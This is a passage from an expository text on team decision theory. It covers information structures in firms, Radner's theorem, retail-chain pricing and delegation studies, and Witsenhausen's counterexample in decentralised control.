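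Messages also take time. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) recounts that Marschak and Radner studied the trade-off between complete and timely information. Suppose the offices exchange reports overnight, and let r be the correlation between an office's demand today and its demand yesterday. Demand at one office is independent of demand at the other. Each office now knows yesterday's demand at both offices and its own demand today. It should respond as headquarters would to the part of today's demand that yesterday's figures predict, and as a separate office would to the unpredicted part of its own demand. The expected payoff is 2 + 0.67r², so with r = 0.8 the day-old reports raise it from 2 to 2.43.

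A headquarters that set both sales figures from yesterday's reports alone would get only 2.67r², or 1.71. The offices would do better acting separately on fresh data, with no reports at all. Headquarters would do better only if r were above about 0.87.

More information never lowers a team's best expected payoff, but this rule doesn't rank two information structures when neither contains the other. Suppose both offices face the same normally distributed demand, which neither sees directly, and a forecast can account for half its variance. The firm can give both offices one shared forecast, or hire two forecasters whose errors are independent. With q = 0.5, the shared forecast yields 0.67 and the separate forecasts yield 0.80. With q = −0.5, extra sales at one office lower the other's costs (perhaps by filling the lorries), and the shared forecast yields 2 while the separate ones yield 1.33.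 Separate forecasts are better when the offices compete for capacity, because the offices are less likely to make the same error at the same time. When the offices lower each other's costs, they benefit from raising and lowering sales together, even if the shared forecast is wrong.

In *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, Ui (2008) credits the general result to the economist Jacques Crémer, who showed in 1990 that shared knowledge is better exactly when the team's actions reinforce each other. In 1972 Varaiya had urged theorists to look for conditions under which one information structure is better than another whatever the payoff. Adding a link meets this standard in the weak sense that it never does harm, but whether one forecaster is better than two depends on the payoff.

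Ui points out that even the rule that more information does no harm can fail when members want different things. He also shows that team mathematics still works for some such groups. Suppose each office keeps its own revenue, pays its own costs and is charged the whole of the factory term 2qa₁a₂. Any change in an office's sales then changes its profit and the firm's payoff by the same amount, so a selfish office follows the team's rules. If the two offices split the charge instead, each sells too much whenever their demands are positively correlated. At q = 0.5 and ρ = 1, each would sell 0.8μᵢ instead of 0.67μᵢ, and the firm's payoff would fall from 1.33 to 1.28.

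### Radner's theorem

The separate rules above came from making each office's rule a best reply to the other's. In the earlier choice between A and B, two people could be stuck at B in just this way. Radner's theorem, published in 1962, is what guarantees that the two offices are not stuck. It applies to static teams and has these conditions:

- in every state, apart from a set with probability zero, the payoff is a concave and differentiable function of all the actions together;
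- the expected payoff has a finite upper limit;
- the expected payoff stays finite when the members change their rules slightly, a condition called local finiteness.

In that case, the joint policy is a team optimum if no member can gain, to first order, by slightly changing a response. Every person-by-person optimum meets this condition when the members can move their actions up or down.

To sketch the proof, suppose some other joint policy were better. Concavity means that moving all the rules a small step towards that policy would raise the expected payoff. Since the payoff is also differentiable, the initial rise is the sum of the rises from moving each member's rule separately. At least one member could therefore have gained by moving alone, which contradicts the assumption that none could. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* notes that the local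 finiteness condition rules out some applications. In 1982, Krainak, Speyer and Marcus found a replacement condition that Ui describes as easier to verify in some cases.

Radner also proved that when the payoff is quadratic with fixed coefficients, and demands and observations are normally distributed, the team optimum is unique and each member's rule is linear in what that member observes. The designer then has to find only a few coefficients, such as the k above, instead of a separate response to every possible demand. Other distributions may require nonlinear rules. For example, if unusually high and unusually low demand at office 1 both tend to go with high demand at office 2, office 1 should hold back in both cases, which a linear rule can't do.

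The payoff in the two-office model is not concave when q is above 1. Take q = 2 and independent demands. The rules a₁ = μ₁ and a₂ = μ₂ are still best replies to each other and still give a payoff of 2. If office 1 alone sells an extra c units every day, the payoff falls by c². But if office 1 sells c more while office 2 sells c less, the payoff rises by 2c², so c = 3 gives the firm 20. The gain keeps growing with c unless sales are limited. The firm should concentrate its sales in one office, but neither office would gain by starting the move alone.

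A team can also get stuck when its payoff is concave but has a kink. Suppose each office supplies one half of a kit, in any amount between 0 and 1, so that the payoff is the smaller of a₁ and a₂. If both supply nothing, neither can raise the payoff alone, because half a kit is worthless. They are at a person-by-person optimum, although the team would get 1 if both supplied 1. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* works through an example with a payoff made of flat pieces joined at such kinks. Linear programming optimises all the rules together, so it does not stop at points where only a joint change would help.

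In *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, Yüksel and Saldi require only that the expected payoff be concave, given everything the team's members observe between them, rather than the payoff in every state. Suppose a machine breaks down on one day in five, independently of demand, and the offices do not find out until later. On those days q is 1.2, and on the others it is 0.2. The payoff is not concave on breakdown days, so Radner's conditions fail. But q averages 0.4, which makes the expected payoff concave, and a₁ = μ₁ and a₂ = μ₂ are still the best rules.

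The restriction to static teams is harder to remove. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) notes that linear rules remain optimal in the normal, quadratic case if any member whose information depends on another member's action also has that member's information. Without this condition, the best rules may not be linear, as the two-controller example will show.

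### Airline seats, bread and paint

The earliest applications of team theory concerned firms much like this one. Beckmann (1958), in *Decision and team problems in airline reservations*, studied an airline that sells a fixed number of seats through many agents. An empty seat is worth nothing after take-off, so the airline must decide, among other things, how many bookings to accept when some passengers will cancel late or fail to appear and others will be waiting on standby. Beckmann calculated the best limit for an example using gamma distributions, a family of skewed curves that fitted the airline data adequately.

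The remaining question is what the agents need to know about one another. Airlines at the time used a centralised system called "sell and record". Beckmann used a simplified model to examine when giving each agent a quota would be just as efficient as that system. For example, suppose two seats remain, and each of two agents independently receives no request with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and two with probability 1/4. They sell 1.625 seats on average with a central record, but 1.5 with a quota of one seat each, because one agent may have to turn a customer away while the other's seat stays empty. If each agent were sure of at least one request, quotas would fill both seats and a central record would not increase sales.

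C. B. McGuire's *Some Team Models of a Sales Organization* (1961) applied the theory to a wholesale bakery. Its salesmen visit the same grocery shops every day and decide how much bread to leave on consignment. Each evening they return to the plant and submit their orders for the next day. McGuire's models treat the organisation as the way these orders are jointly formed, and leave out advertising, prices, product design and the search for new customers. He chose a simple business that was easy to quantify because the theory is meant to prescribe exact decisions, and he accepted that the results might be of limited general interest. If the ovens are close to capacity, the salesmen have the same problem as the two offices, because a large order from one makes bread for the others more expensive.

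*Quadratic Teams, Information Economics and Aggregate Planning* (Kriebel, 1968) comes closest to the model in this section. It connects quadratic teams with research on production planning and gives a numerical example based on a well-known model of production and employment in a paint factory.

These papers led to little applied work. In 1972 Varaiya found that team theorists consistently cited only two applications, Beckmann's and McGuire's, although the theory was 17 years old. He suspected that one reason was that optimal rules seemed considerably harder to compute for a team than for a single decision-maker.

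Headquarters can have one department forecast demand and another decide on sales, so if a new machine changes q, only the second department has to change its formula. Separate offices with correlated demands need some of their extra work because q and ρ enter the same coefficient, so any change in the factory or the forecasts means working out the rules again. With two offices this takes one line of algebra, but with many offices and a payoff that is not quadratic it can become a very large search.

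A distributed design can also be more reliable, which a comparison of how much computing each design needs leaves out. Varaiya describes a study of oscillators in different places that have to run at the same frequency. A central design would make one of them the master clock. In the distributed design, each oscillator adjusts to an average of the frequencies it receives from some of the others, and this simple feedback is enough to bring them all to the same frequency. If a link breaks, the oscillators in each group that is still connected stay synchronized. The two offices' payoff has no term for a failed link, so their pooled benchmark doesn't measure this kind of reliability.

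*TeamGym* (2026), a set of team problems for AI agents, argues, much as Varaiya did, that classical team theory mostly studied the properties of policies and gave little attention to how members could learn or compute them. It also drops the assumption that members can easily pass on what they know. Its agents share a payoff, but have to find the relevant facts in source material and send them in messages of limited length. In the two-office model, by contrast, μᵢ is a single number that the office already knows and can pass on in one short message.

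## A retail chain that coordinates through prices and totals

Unlike the two sales offices, a large retail chain has far too many facts to share them all, but most of its decisions depend on only a few. Wentworth's example in *Distributed Decisions* is a cashier in upstate New York whose employer has an assembly line in Shenzhen. The cashier does not need to know what happens at station 13 of that line. But if the station starts spending 10 cents more on each item, the cashier has to charge about 10 cents more. If the line stops for a day and makes 10,000 fewer items, the company's cashiers must together sell 10,000 fewer.

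The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic version of this argument in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as an idle machine or a ship with room for more cargo, and that the people on the spot cannot pass all of it to a central planner in time. In his main example, a source of tin disappears or somebody finds a new use for the metal. The price of tin rises, and users everywhere economise on it without needing to know which of these happened. Hayek was writing about whole economies, where people trade for their own ends. The stores in a chain share one goal, so only his point about information applies directly to them.

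### One price for two stores

A chain has one warehouse and two stores. A delivery of q units is worth 12q − q²/2 at store 1 and 8q − q²/2 at store 2, so a little more stock is worth 12 − q per unit at store 1 and 8 − q at store 2. The chain does best when these per-unit values are equal, because otherwise it would gain by moving stock from the store with the lower value to the store with the higher one.

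The warehouse can bring this about by announcing an internal price p and letting each store order until another unit is worth p to it. The stores then order 12 − p and 8 − p, or 20 − 2p in total. With 10 units in stock, orders match the stock at a price of 5. The stores order 7 and 3, and the stock is worth 79 to the chain, compared with 75 if each store received half. With 6 units, the price has to be 7, and the orders are 5 and 1. If the warehouse leaves the price at 5 when its stock falls to 6, the stores still order 7 and 3, which is 4 units more than the warehouse has.

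The warehouse needs two totals to compute the price: its stock, S, and the sum of what the first bit of stock is worth at each store, which is 20. The price is (20 − S)/2, whether the 20 is made up of 12 and 8 or of 11 and 9. The warehouse can also find the price by trial. At a price of 4, the stores order 8 and 4, which is 2 more than a stock of 10. Each increase of 1 in the price lowers total orders by 2, so the warehouse should raise the price to 5. With a thousand such stores, it would still need only its stock, the total of the orders and the number of stores. If some stores responded more strongly to the price than others, it would need one more total to measure the combined response.

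The warehouse can work out the right price from the 20 alone only when both stores order something. With 2 units in stock, the formula gives a price of 9, at which store 2 would have to order −1 units. The right price is 10, with both units going to store 1.

The factory can also use the price. When the warehouse has 6 units, a seventh would add 6.75 to the chain's total, just below the price of 7. If the factory can make and ship another unit for less than that, it should, and its managers don't need to know anything about the stores' customers.

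Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, describes a procedure in which each party needs to know very little. Someone announces a complete proposal, and each member answers yes or no using only private knowledge. If the proposal is a price of 5 with orders of 7 and 3, store 1 checks that 12 − 7 = 5, store 2 checks that 8 − 3 = 5, and the warehouse checks that 7 + 3 = 10. If all three answer yes, the plan is the best one, even though nobody has seen all the facts. An old claim in economics is that prices carry exactly as much information as an efficient allocation requires, and that any method without prices has to transmit more. Marschak considers this claim too loose to prove without precise definitions and explicit assumptions.

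### Orders as messages

A chain often has to act before its prices settle. Groves and Radner examined what managers can achieve after a single exchange of prices and orders.

The warehouse that announced a price of 5 and then found only 6 units on its shelves can still use the orders for 7 and 3, because it knows which price the stores were responding to. Adding that price to each order gives the 12 in store 1's formula and the 8 in store 2's, so the warehouse can work out the best allocation for any stock. With 6 units, it should cut each order by 2, which gives the stores 5 and 1, as a price of 7 would have done. The late price does harm only if the warehouse treats the orders as final. For example, if it filled them as they arrived and store 2's came first, each store would get 3 units and the stock would be worth 51 instead of 55.

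In Groves and Radner's model, each manager also makes a local decision before learning how much of the resource will arrive, as when a store has to book staff ahead of a delivery. Groves and Radner compare a single exchange of prices and orders with full reports, in which the managers tell the centre everything they know about their own operations, and find that both give the same expected payoff. This is because the best allocation depends on only one combination of the things a manager knows about local conditions for each resource, and the manager's order reveals that combination.

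Managers could do better if each knew everyone else's conditions, because they could then predict their own deliveries exactly. But this advantage becomes negligible relative to the value of communication when there are many enterprises whose conditions vary independently, because the average of many orders is easy to predict.

Groves and Radner also found that the best local decisions do not maximise profit at any common price. The two stores show why. If the stock is fixed and store 1 orders one more unit, the warehouse has to cut both orders by another half unit, so store 1 receives only half a unit more. Store 1 should allow for this when it books staff, whereas a store maximising profit at a common price would expect the full unit. With 100 stores, store 1 would receive 0.99 of a unit more, and the difference would hardly matter.

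These results assume quadratic payoffs like those of the two stores, although Groves and Radner mention approximate versions for other cases. Groves showed separately that even selfish managers would follow the team's rules if each enterprise's profit were suitably defined. The charge for the resource would then have to depend on the quantity delivered, as with a quantity discount.

### When a price is not enough

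Equalising the value of extra stock across stores works because extra stock is worth less to a store the more it already has. Suppose instead that a product sells well only from a large display, so that q units are worth q²/2 at either of two stores, and each store has room for 10. With 15 units, the best plan is to send 10 to one store and 5 to the other. No price will make a store order 5, because at any price it does better with either 10 units or none. With 10 units, the best plan is to send them all to one store. At a price of 5, each store is indifferent between ordering 10 and ordering none, so somebody still has to tell them which one should order.

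Prices can also fail to economise on information. In *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, Arrow (1982) studied a product that needs several resources in fixed proportions. For example, a chain makes each hamper from one basket and one cheese. One manager holds the baskets and another the cheeses, and each knows only their own stock. The two stocks are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A hamper is worth 1, and a basket or a cheese sold separately is worth 0.25. Each manager decides how much to send to the packing room, where anything left over goes to waste.

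Arrow proved that the best rule is for each manager to send stock up to a common ceiling and sell the rest separately. Let P be the probability that a manager's stock is above the ceiling. Raising the ceiling slightly produces more hampers only if both stocks are above it, which has probability P². It costs 0.25 for each manager who has more to send, or 0.5P on average. The two are equal when P = 0.5, so the ceiling should be 5.

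| Rule | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Make no hampers | 2.50 |
| Send everything to the packing room | 3.33 |
| Send up to 5 of each | 3.54 |
| Pooled benchmark | 4.17 |

Headquarters can set the ceiling before either manager has counted the stock, and nobody has to send a message afterwards. If headquarters announced prices instead, each manager would offer the whole stock, so headquarters would learn everything in the first round.

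Arrow used the example to criticise the usual theory of decentralised allocation. He wrote that economists justified decentralisation by the cost of sending information, then looked for procedures that still reached the full optimum. That makes sense only if the cost is positive but close to zero. Team theory, by contrast, does not require the hamper managers to reach the pooled benchmark.

### What counts as a resource

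In the examples so far, stock and money were obviously resources. Wentworth wants a definition of resources that does not take this for granted. Coherence theorems, such as his earlier argument from Pareto efficiency to expected utility, assume that we already know what counts as a resource. To use these theorems to find agents in a physical system, researchers need to identify resources without first assuming that an agent wants them.

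Wentworth proposes to start from how distant decisions interact. By what he calls the Telephone Theorem, distant parts of a large system interact only through a relatively small amount of summary information. Resources are, roughly, the summaries that decisions can change and that add up across decisions, like the dollars spent and the items made in Shenzhen and New York. He requires that more of a resource is always better and that the total is the sum of what each decision contributes or uses. He supports the second requirement with his earlier argument that one can write the information relevant at a distance as a sum over local variables. He calls the whole proposal "still just an intuitive story".

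If this is right, the company's marketing department should act as though it had a utility function over advertisements, because otherwise it could run the same advertisements with fewer resources.

The two stores help to show how resources differ from other summaries. Stock is a resource, provided that the chain can leave some of it unused, because 12q − q²/2 falls when q is above 12. The figure of 20 that the warehouse uses to set its price is also a sum over the stores, but it isn't a resource, because it describes demand and nobody can spend it. Wentworth makes a similar exception for facts about concrete, which somebody could learn from the shop's walls and apply to the factory's. The internal price isn't a resource either, since adding up prices at different stores gives nothing useful. In the hamper example, the most useful number for both managers is the smaller of the two stocks,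 which summarises the stocks but isn't their sum. Requiring additivity therefore restricts how decisions may interact.

Leon Lang raised a more basic difficulty in the comments. He understood a resource as something one can use up, but the Telephone Theorem concerns information that survives over long distances. He partly answered this objection by noting that money he spends is gone for him, but the person he pays can use it. He also wondered whether information was the more fundamental resource, since a person who needs money must first know how to earn it.

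Wentworth replied that he shared most of these confusions. He thought that resources had to be more than well-preserved summaries, and that the missing condition probably involved additivity and control or "ownership". He added that his posts had not established what distinguishes an action from an observation, or over what kind of distance a summary has to survive.

Ownership matters even in the two-store example. When the stores order 7 and 3 units from a warehouse that has 6, the totals show that the orders exceed the stock, but not which store is entitled to the goods. The warehouse could settle the conflict because it had the authority to cut both orders.

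### Why firms do not pool everything

Two stores could send the warehouse all their data, but in a large chain, combining the data takes time, even if everyone has the same goal and nobody hides information. In *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm* (1996), Radner uses a model he published in 1993 to show how long this takes.

The task in the model is to add up N numbers, as the warehouse has to do with its orders. The result holds for any operation in which the grouping of the items makes no difference, so it also covers clerks who merge reports. Suppose a chain has 64 stores that each send in one report, and a clerk takes an hour to merge two reports into one. Combining all the reports takes 63 merges, so a single clerk needs 63 hours. Eight clerks can each merge eight reports in 7 hours and then combine their eight results in three more one-hour rounds, for a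 total of 10 hours. With 32 clerks, the number of reports halves every hour, and the job takes 6 hours.

Hiring more than 32 clerks would not help, because each merger needs two reports and there are only 64 to begin with. The number of reports can at best halve each hour, so N reports take at least log₂ N hours. Doubling the chain to 128 stores adds an hour, however many clerks it hires. Radner calls this the "iron law of delay". Faster clerks would shorten each step, but the number of steps would still grow with the chain.

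Delay makes the reports less valuable, as it did for the two sales offices. In Radner's example, a firm takes a year to process its sales figures, so the production plan based on them is probably out of date. The clerks also cost money. Radner estimated that between a third and a half of employees in American firms, or even more, processed information or supported those who did. He noted that reading and digesting memos was still expensive, even though sending them had become cheap. He concluded that in all but "the tiniest organisations" it is inefficient for every decision to use all the available information.

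Two other models give different reasons for dividing this work. Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont (1994) assumed that people become faster at handling a type of information they see often, so a firm gains from having specialists, but those specialists must spend time communicating with each other. In a model by Luis Garicano (2000), workers solve common problems themselves and pass unusual ones up to people with rarer knowledge. A store manager would deal with a late delivery alone but call headquarters about a suspected case of food poisoning. Headquarters would never hear about most problems, so its specialists would have time for the few that needed them.

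### How much local information chains use

Prices within US food store chains hardly vary with customers' incomes, which suggests that local information is not the main influence on prices. In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017; journal version 2019) used scanner data on 1,365 products in 9,415 stores from 2006 to 2014. Within a chain, prices were only about 0.5 per cent higher for each extra $10,000 of income per head among a store's customers. Between chains, prices were 4.2 per cent higher for the same difference in income.

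To judge what this costs, DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated how sharply each store's sales fall when its prices rise. If a 1 per cent price increase lowers sales by e per cent, the most profitable price in their model is e/(e − 1) times the cost of supplying one more unit. In a typical chain, e ranges from about 2.2 at stores with less price-sensitive customers to 2.8 at stores with more sensitive ones. The less sensitive group should be charged 17 per cent more, but the actual difference was 0.4 per cent. They estimated that the median chain could earn another $16.1 million a year, or 1.6 per cent of its revenue, by setting the best price at each store.

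By the same formula, the 10-cent cost increase in Wentworth's example should raise the price by about 18 cents at the first group of stores and 16 cents at the second. His 10-cent price increase keeps the profit per item constant. Both groups need the same news from Shenzhen, but the best price increase depends on local customers.

Mergers provide the clearest evidence that chains, rather than local conditions, determine these prices. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found 114 stores that moved from one chain to another in eight episodes. The stores' prices followed the old chain's before the change and the new chain's soon afterwards, although their customers had not systematically changed. These lasting price changes also provided a check on the profit estimate, which relies on how customers respond from week to week. Over the longer run, a 1 per cent change in price changed sales at these stores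 by about 1.4 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent in the short run. Stores whose customers were more price-sensitive in the short run still tended to have more price-sensitive customers in the long run.

A lack of pooled information explains these findings poorly. Headquarters can look up local incomes in public statistics, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow's results suggest that a chain could gain a lot just by adjusting all of a store's prices by one factor based on local income. From conversations with people in the industry, DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that inertia matters most. Pricing teams have limited time and expertise, and a new method has to fit existing budgets and regional targets. The chain's problem resembles Radner's more than Hayek's, since headquarters could get the facts but nobody has turned them into prices. Managers also worried that customers would resent paying different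 prices at different branches.

Some chains may choose uniform prices because they are more profitable. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) describes a Columbia Business School study of 11 million store-level observations of digital camera sales in 1,600 local markets. The researchers found that a large chain can earn more with a national price than with local ones, depending on the competition, possibly because a chain committed to a national price cannot start a local price war. DellaVigna and Gentzkow could not rule this out for food stores, but they found no sign that chains with more competitors nearby had more uniform prices.

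Not all chains behave alike, either. *Why Do Prices Differ Across Stores* (2026) contrasts their result with a 2008 study by Ellickson and Misra, which found more local pricing that took account of customers' demographics. It also notes that whether the store or the chain sets prices does not fully explain how much they vary.

*Coordination and Organization Design* (Dessein, Lo and Minami, 2022) studies delegation in 12 large general stores around Tokyo that belong to one company. Some of the coordination works through totals. Headquarters divides its sales goal among regions, the regions divide theirs among stores, and managers then set targets for departments. But the department managers also meet every day to coordinate displays, promotions, staffing and delivery times. A store may have to organise a themed event at short notice because a foreign ambassador is coming, and the food and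 clothing departments can't work out from their sales targets how to do that together.

The model is about who should make a decision that other departments have to match, a department manager or the general manager. If the managers share a goal, the choice reduces to a short comparison. Let v be the variance of local conditions, and let b be the cost of a mismatch between departments multiplied by the chance that they fail to coordinate on their own.

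- The department manager sees local conditions, but responds only partly to them because the other departments may not follow. The expected loss is vb/(1 + b).
- The general manager learns about local conditions only with probability h, but can coordinate the departments perfectly. The expected loss is v(1 − h).

With h = 0.5, central control loses 0.5v. Delegation loses 0.2v when b = 0.25 and 0.8v when b = 4. Greater volatility raises v and so widens the gap between the two losses, which favours delegation when coordination is unimportant and central control when it is important. A less well-informed general manager (a lower h) always makes delegation more attractive.

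Dessein and colleagues tested this by surveying all 189 department managers, of whom 168 gave complete enough answers to use. They counted how many of 15 tasks were part of each manager's job, and asked how unpredictable local demand was and how much the job depended on coordination with others. Where coordination mattered relatively little, managers facing highly unpredictable demand had about 28 per cent more tasks than those facing predictable demand. Where it mattered most, they had about 10 per cent fewer. The reversal came from tasks that involve several departments, such as marketing, customer service and e-commerce.

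Volatility is not the same as missing information, so the researchers also estimated how hard it was for a superior to understand local conditions, using the gap in experience between the department manager and the superior. Managers with much more experience than their superiors had more tasks, and this depended little on how much coordination the job required. This is the field result most directly relevant to unpooled information. However, the survey covers a single company that did not assign tasks at random, and it counted a task as part of a manager's job even if the superior shared in the decisions.

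## Two controllers, where the first one's action is the second one's evidence

The retail chain's stores could pass information to the warehouse through their orders, which cost nothing to send and arrived exactly as sent. Many decision-makers have no such channel, so whoever acts later has to infer what an earlier colleague knew from that colleague's actions.

The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen constructed a very small problem of this kind in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968). It showed that linear rules are not always best for a linear system with quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. Some engineers had believed they were, but Witsenhausen pointed out that theorists had proved this only for a single controller with perfect memory.

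### The problem

The state of the system is a number x₀, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Two controllers act in turn:

1. The first controller observes x₀ exactly and shifts it by u₁, so that the state becomes x₁ = x₀ + u₁. This costs k²u₁².
2. The second controller observes y = x₁ + v, where the noise v is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. It then chooses u₂, at a cost of (x₁ − u₂)².

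The controllers form a team, because both aim to minimise the expected total cost. The second controller only has to guess x₁. Researchers usually set k = 0.2 and σ = 5, so moving the state by 5 costs 1, the same as a guess that is wrong by 1.

A single agent with perfect recall could avoid all costs by leaving the state where it is, remembering x₀ and giving it as her guess, so the pooled benchmark is 0. Without recall, the controller that knows the state incurs a cost for moving it, and the one that can guess at no cost has only a noisy reading.

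In the static teams of the earlier sections, no member's action changed what another member observed. Here u₁ is part of y, so the first controller's rule determines both what the second has to guess and how clearly y reveals it. The first controller can therefore signal through its action, choosing it partly for what it lets the second infer.

### Linear rules and steps

Suppose first that the first controller multiplies the state by a constant, so that x₁ = λx₀. The second controller's best guess is then also linear in y, and the expected total cost is

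k²σ²(1 − λ)² + λ²σ²/(1 + λ²σ²).

The first term is the cost of moving the state, and the second is the error that remains after the noisy reading. With the usual numbers, leaving the state alone (λ = 1) costs 25/26, or 0.9615, and moving it to 0 every time (λ = 0) costs 1. The lowest cost under a linear rule is 0.96, which the controllers can reach by keeping either 95.8 per cent or 4.2 per cent of the state. Zhu and Başar (2026) calculate in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that the best linear rule improves on leaving the state alone by only 0.16 per cent.

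Witsenhausen instead moved the state to 5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The second controller then only has to tell 5 from −5. The midpoint is five standard deviations of the noise away from each, so a reading falls on the wrong side about once in 3.5 million times. The average size of x₀ is 3.99, so the expected squared move is 25 − 2 × 5 × 3.99 + 25, or about 10.1, and moving the state costs 0.404 on average. Because the second controller's errors are so rare, the total is also 0.404, less than half the cost of the best linear rule.

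Zhu and Başar show that moving to 4 or −4 lowers the cost further. They prove without a computer that the cost of this rule is below 0.3742, and they find numerically that the best rule with two values has a cost of about 0.3648.

Two values are a poor fit for states near 0, which have to move a long way, and for the occasional state beyond 10. Another simple rule is to round the state to the nearest multiple of 7. The expected squared move then falls to about 4.1, which contributes 0.163 to the expected cost. The noise exceeds 3.5 in either direction with probability 0.00047, and each resulting misreading adds 49 to the cost, which raises the expected cost by 0.023.

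| First controller's rule | Cost of moving | Cost of wrong guesses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the state to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave the state alone | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| Best linear rule (keep 95.8 per cent) | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.96 |
| Move to 5 or −5 | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
| Round to a multiple of 7 | 0.163 | 0.023 | 0.186 |
| Best known rule | | | about 0.167 |

The 0.167 in the last row comes from *Deterministic Annealing Optimization for Witsenhausen's and Related Decentralized Stochastic Control Problems* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2016). Their rule has five steps on each side of zero, and each step slopes gently upwards. A small slope helps because it shortens every move. With a slope of s, the penalty for moving falls by roughly a fraction 2s, while the extra uncertainty for the second controller grows only with s². Their search began with a single sloping line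 and a lot of deliberate randomness in the rule. As they reduced the randomness, the line split into more steps. Earlier researchers had reached 0.16692462 with four steps, and the fifth lowered this only to 0.16692291.

The advantage of step rules over linear ones varies greatly with k and σ. At k = 0.63 and σ = 5, Mehmetoglu and colleagues found a six-step rule with a cost of 0.844, compared with 0.961 for the best linear rule. At k = 0.01 and σ = 500, the best linear rule has a cost of nearly 1. Grover, Park and Sahai (2010), in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, calculate that rounding to values spaced 9.92 apart lowers this to 0.00089, a reduction of more than a thousandfold.

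### Why the linear pair is hard to leave

The best linear pair is a person-by-person optimum, like both people choosing B in Hi-Lo. Witsenhausen proved that if either controller keeps its linear rule, the other can't improve on its own. If the second controller's guess is linear in its reading, that controller doesn't treat 5 and −5 as the only possible values, so the first gains nothing by moving the state there. If the first controller uses a linear rule, x₁ can take any value, and the best guess is linear. A designer who improved one rule at a time would therefore stop at 0.96 and never find the step rules.

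Radner's theorem on static teams rules out such stopping points when the cost is convex. Here the cost is not convex in the first controller's rule. Leaving the state alone costs 0.96 and moving it to 0 costs 1, but halving it, which is the rule halfway between those two, costs 1.11. If the cost were convex, the halfway rule could not cost more than both of the others.

Longer chains have more such stopping points. Zhu and Başar add a middle controller, which sees a noisy version of x₁ and can move the state again, also at k = 0.2, before a third controller makes the guess from another noisy reading. Even with the first two controllers restricted to linear rules, Zhu and Başar found three local minima. In one, the first controller removes nearly all of the state. In another, the first two controllers do almost nothing. Each of these plans has a cost of 0.958. In the third, the first two controllers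 divide the work, which lowers the cost to 0.901. This plan has the lowest cost only when σ is between about 4.68 and 5.31. At either end of that range the best plan found changes abruptly, so a designer who adjusted the rules gradually as σ changed would be left with the wrong plan.

### What remains unproved

Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of rules exists, but nobody has found it for the usual parameter values or established its exact cost. Zhu and Başar write that no closed-form solution is known even for two controllers. The method of Mehmetoglu and colleagues is not guaranteed in general to reach the global optimum, so 0.167 is only an upper limit on that cost.

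Grover and colleagues derived a lower limit on the cost of any strategy and found numerically that evenly spaced rounding has a cost at most eight times that limit for all k and σ. At k = 0.01 and σ = 500 the limit is 0.00032, so the rounding rule's cost is within a factor of three of the optimum.

Mehmetoglu and colleagues cite a proof by Yihong Wu and Sergio Verdú that the best first rule cannot consist of straight pieces, and the steps in their own solution curve very slightly. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) gives conditions under which rules with finitely many values, which are made of flat pieces, can still come arbitrarily close to the optimal cost, and shows that Witsenhausen's problem satisfies them.

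Lu and Li (2026) make a much stronger claim in a recent preprint, *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. They say they have found exactly which values of k and σ make a linear pair optimal. By their formula, linear rules are best for every k when σ is at most 0.5. At σ = 5, they are best only when k is at least about 1.98, nearly ten times the usual value. Lu and Li also claim that for smaller k, the ratio x₁/x₀ does not approach a fixed value as x₀ grows, and no formula made of finitely many pieces of familiar functions, such as polynomials and exponentials, can describe the best rule exactly. If they are right, that would explain why nobody has written the solution down.

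Their numerical evidence is consistent with the claim but does not settle it. They tested 106 combinations of k and σ for which linear rules should not be optimal, and found a better rule in 39. They note that such a search can miss gains confined to very rare states. They found no improvement in the 86 combinations for which linear rules should be optimal. Lu and Li also state that an AI model helped expand their arguments into detailed derivations, so the proof needs independent checking.

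### Three kinds of information structure

Control theorists classify a team problem by how its members' actions and information are connected.

- In a static structure, such as that of the two sales offices, actions do not affect observations.
- In a partially nested structure, a member whose observation depends on someone else's action also knows everything that person knew when acting.
- In a non-classical structure, at least one member's observation depends on an action whose basis that member does not know. Witsenhausen's second controller is in this position, because u₁ affects y but the second controller does not know x₀.

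Perfect recall is stricter than partial nesting because it covers every earlier decision, not just those that affected what the member observes. Under partial nesting, two branches of a firm that never influence each other's observations don't have to share their information.

In 1972, Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu proved that linear rules (which may include a constant) are optimal in every partially nested team with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. A change to Witsenhausen's problem shows why. Suppose the first controller has only a noisy reading z = x₀ + w, where w also has variance 1 and is independent of v, and the second controller sees both z and y. The second controller knows the first's rule, so it can work out u₁ from z and subtract it from y. This leaves x₀ + v, whatever the first controller's rule.

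The first controller can't make this information clearer by moving the state, so it has no reason to signal. It should leave the state alone, and the second should combine its two readings of x₀. The expected cost is 1/(1/25 + 1 + 1), or about 0.49. The same subtraction works for any number of members. Once each member has subtracted the effects of the actions it can reconstruct, the problem is equivalent to a static team problem, for which Radner's result gives the linear rules.

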